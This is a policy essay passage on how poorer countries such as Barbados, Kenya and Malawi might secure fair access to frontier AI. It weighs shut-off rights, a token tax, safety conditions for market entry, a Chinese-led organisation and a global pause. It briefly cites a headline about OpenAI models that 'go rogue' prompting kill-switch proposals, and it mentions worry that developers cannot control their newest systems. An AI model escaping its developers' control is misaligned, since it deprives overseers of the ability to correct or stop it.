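Any customer of a hosted model can already stop sending it requests, so the shut-off right that Mottley wants would have to add something. It might let a government cancel every public agency's access at once, or stop an AI agent already running in its tax system. Ministries could write either power into a contract and require a test of it before they pay. Neither power would stop an attack from abroad that used someone else's model.

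Some American lawmakers also want a switch that would let the US government order AI tools that threaten the public to be shut down, according to Nationnews' *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). For a hospital in Barbados, that is close to the opposite of what Mottley asked for, because officials in Washington could turn off a tool its doctors were using.

Poorer countries need protection from suddenly losing access to AI as much as they need the freedom to leave a supplier. T7's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), written for the G7, recommends binding access rights and continuity clauses. A contract could let the buyer stop at any time but require the supplier to give six months' notice, though it couldn't override an American export order.

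### Taxing tokens where people use them

A token tax would let countries without a frontier AI developer, such as Barbados, raise revenue from their residents' use of frontier models. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a percentage surcharge on a customer's bill, which the AI company would pay to the government of the customer's country. If Barbados set the tax at 10 per cent, it would receive 10 cents for every $1 of tokens sold to a customer there, even if the data centre was in Virginia. Only AI companies above a certain revenue would have to collect the tax, and only on sales to final users, not to businesses that buy AI to build their own products.

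If 500,000 people in a country each spent $60 a year on AI, a 10 per cent tax would raise $3 million, enough to hire 150 security specialists at $20,000 each. The tax would raise nothing from people on free plans, who may be most of the users.

The company would pay the tax but might well pass it on to customers. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that higher prices could exclude people who can only just afford AI. The burden would be heaviest in languages that models split into more tokens. If a question costs 3.5 cents in English and five times as much in another language, a 10 per cent tax would be 0.35 cents on the first and 1.75 cents on the second. Irwin and colleagues suggest setting separate rates by language. A 2 per cent rate on the second question would make the two taxes equal.

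Collecting the tax is harder than it sounds, because a company could under-report its tokens. Irwin and colleagues propose three steps:

1. The cloud company that runs the model makes its own count, and officials compare it with the developer's.
2. If that fails, officials charge a standard amount based on average use of that kind of model.
3. If that fails too, auditors examine how the model generated its answers.

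They concede that nobody has solved the first two steps, so for now officials would need the third, which takes skills few tax offices have. A small country might do better to start with ordinary invoices. Kenya already charges value added tax on digital services from foreign suppliers. Neither method would catch a company running an open model on its own machines.

The United States could also retaliate, as it threatened to do with tariffs when European countries taxed digital services. Irwin and colleagues answer that a coalition would be harder to pressure, citing the EU, which passed its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition. Kenya and Barbados would be much safer in a coalition with the EU than in one without it. Irwin and colleagues would also consider waiting until AI profits are very large. That would make the tax easier to accept but would leave hospital software unpatched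 in the meantime.

### Safety as the price of entry

Macron's proposal also relies on the EU's market size. At Bridgetown, he argued that companies should have to agree to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before selling in a market, allAfrica reported. Developers would pay for the extra safety work to keep their European customers.

Without such a condition, companies can drop the promises they make. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse, 4 December) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments to "responsible development" that followed a meeting with King Charles. Pledges like these can still lead companies to compare their practices and set a minimum standard.

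Macron's condition would help a clinic in Malawi only indirectly. If a developer sells one version of a model everywhere, Malawians get the safeguards that Europeans demanded. But European officials are unlikely to insist on tests in Chichewa, so African governments would probably have to ask for them together. A government could also use a vague principle to keep out a foreign competitor in the name of safety.

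### China's organisation

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. The offer appeals to countries that American companies and officials have kept waiting. China has clear reasons to fund the organization, since it would gain customers for its companies and influence over technical standards. By the following summer, the conferences in Geneva and Shanghai, both of which Guterres addressed, had become part of a widening divide between the US and China (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026).

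*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) argues that rivalry between the two countries strongly shapes how AI's benefits spread. Competition can help a poorer country such as Kenya, which can ask each side to improve on the other's offer. It becomes harmful if each side demands loyalty, or if a hospital has to meet two contradictory sets of rules.

A binding promise to keep releasing strong open weights would help members far more than free hosted services. Members would also need a real vote on the organisation's rules. Otherwise, a country that had objected to depending on decisions made in San Francisco and Washington would depend on Shanghai instead.

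### A pause for everyone

More than 60 civil society groups and experts reject sharing frontier AI more widely and want a moratorium on it for everyone. The other proposals don't address their valid point that if developers cannot control their newest systems, giving people fair access to them would also spread the danger.

A moratorium on frontier AI development needs the consent of very few governments, mainly those of the United States and China, so most of the world would again have little say. Each of the two would have to believe that the other had stopped. Companies and their investors would lose the most money, and patients would miss out on benefits that later models might have brought. The main new risk would be a secret project, because whoever ran it would have no competitors.

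A pause wouldn't remove existing inequality by itself, because approved users would keep Mythos 5.2 while other applicants would still be waiting. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) tries to address this with a draft treaty that combines a limit on computing power with an article on sharing AI's benefits. That article only requires states to "collaborate in good-faith", so a poorer country would find it hard to sue over a breach.

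Even an unequal pause, though, would help defenders a great deal in practice. The tax office with six months of repairs to do would only have to do them once, against attackers with today's tools, instead of starting again whenever a stronger model came out.
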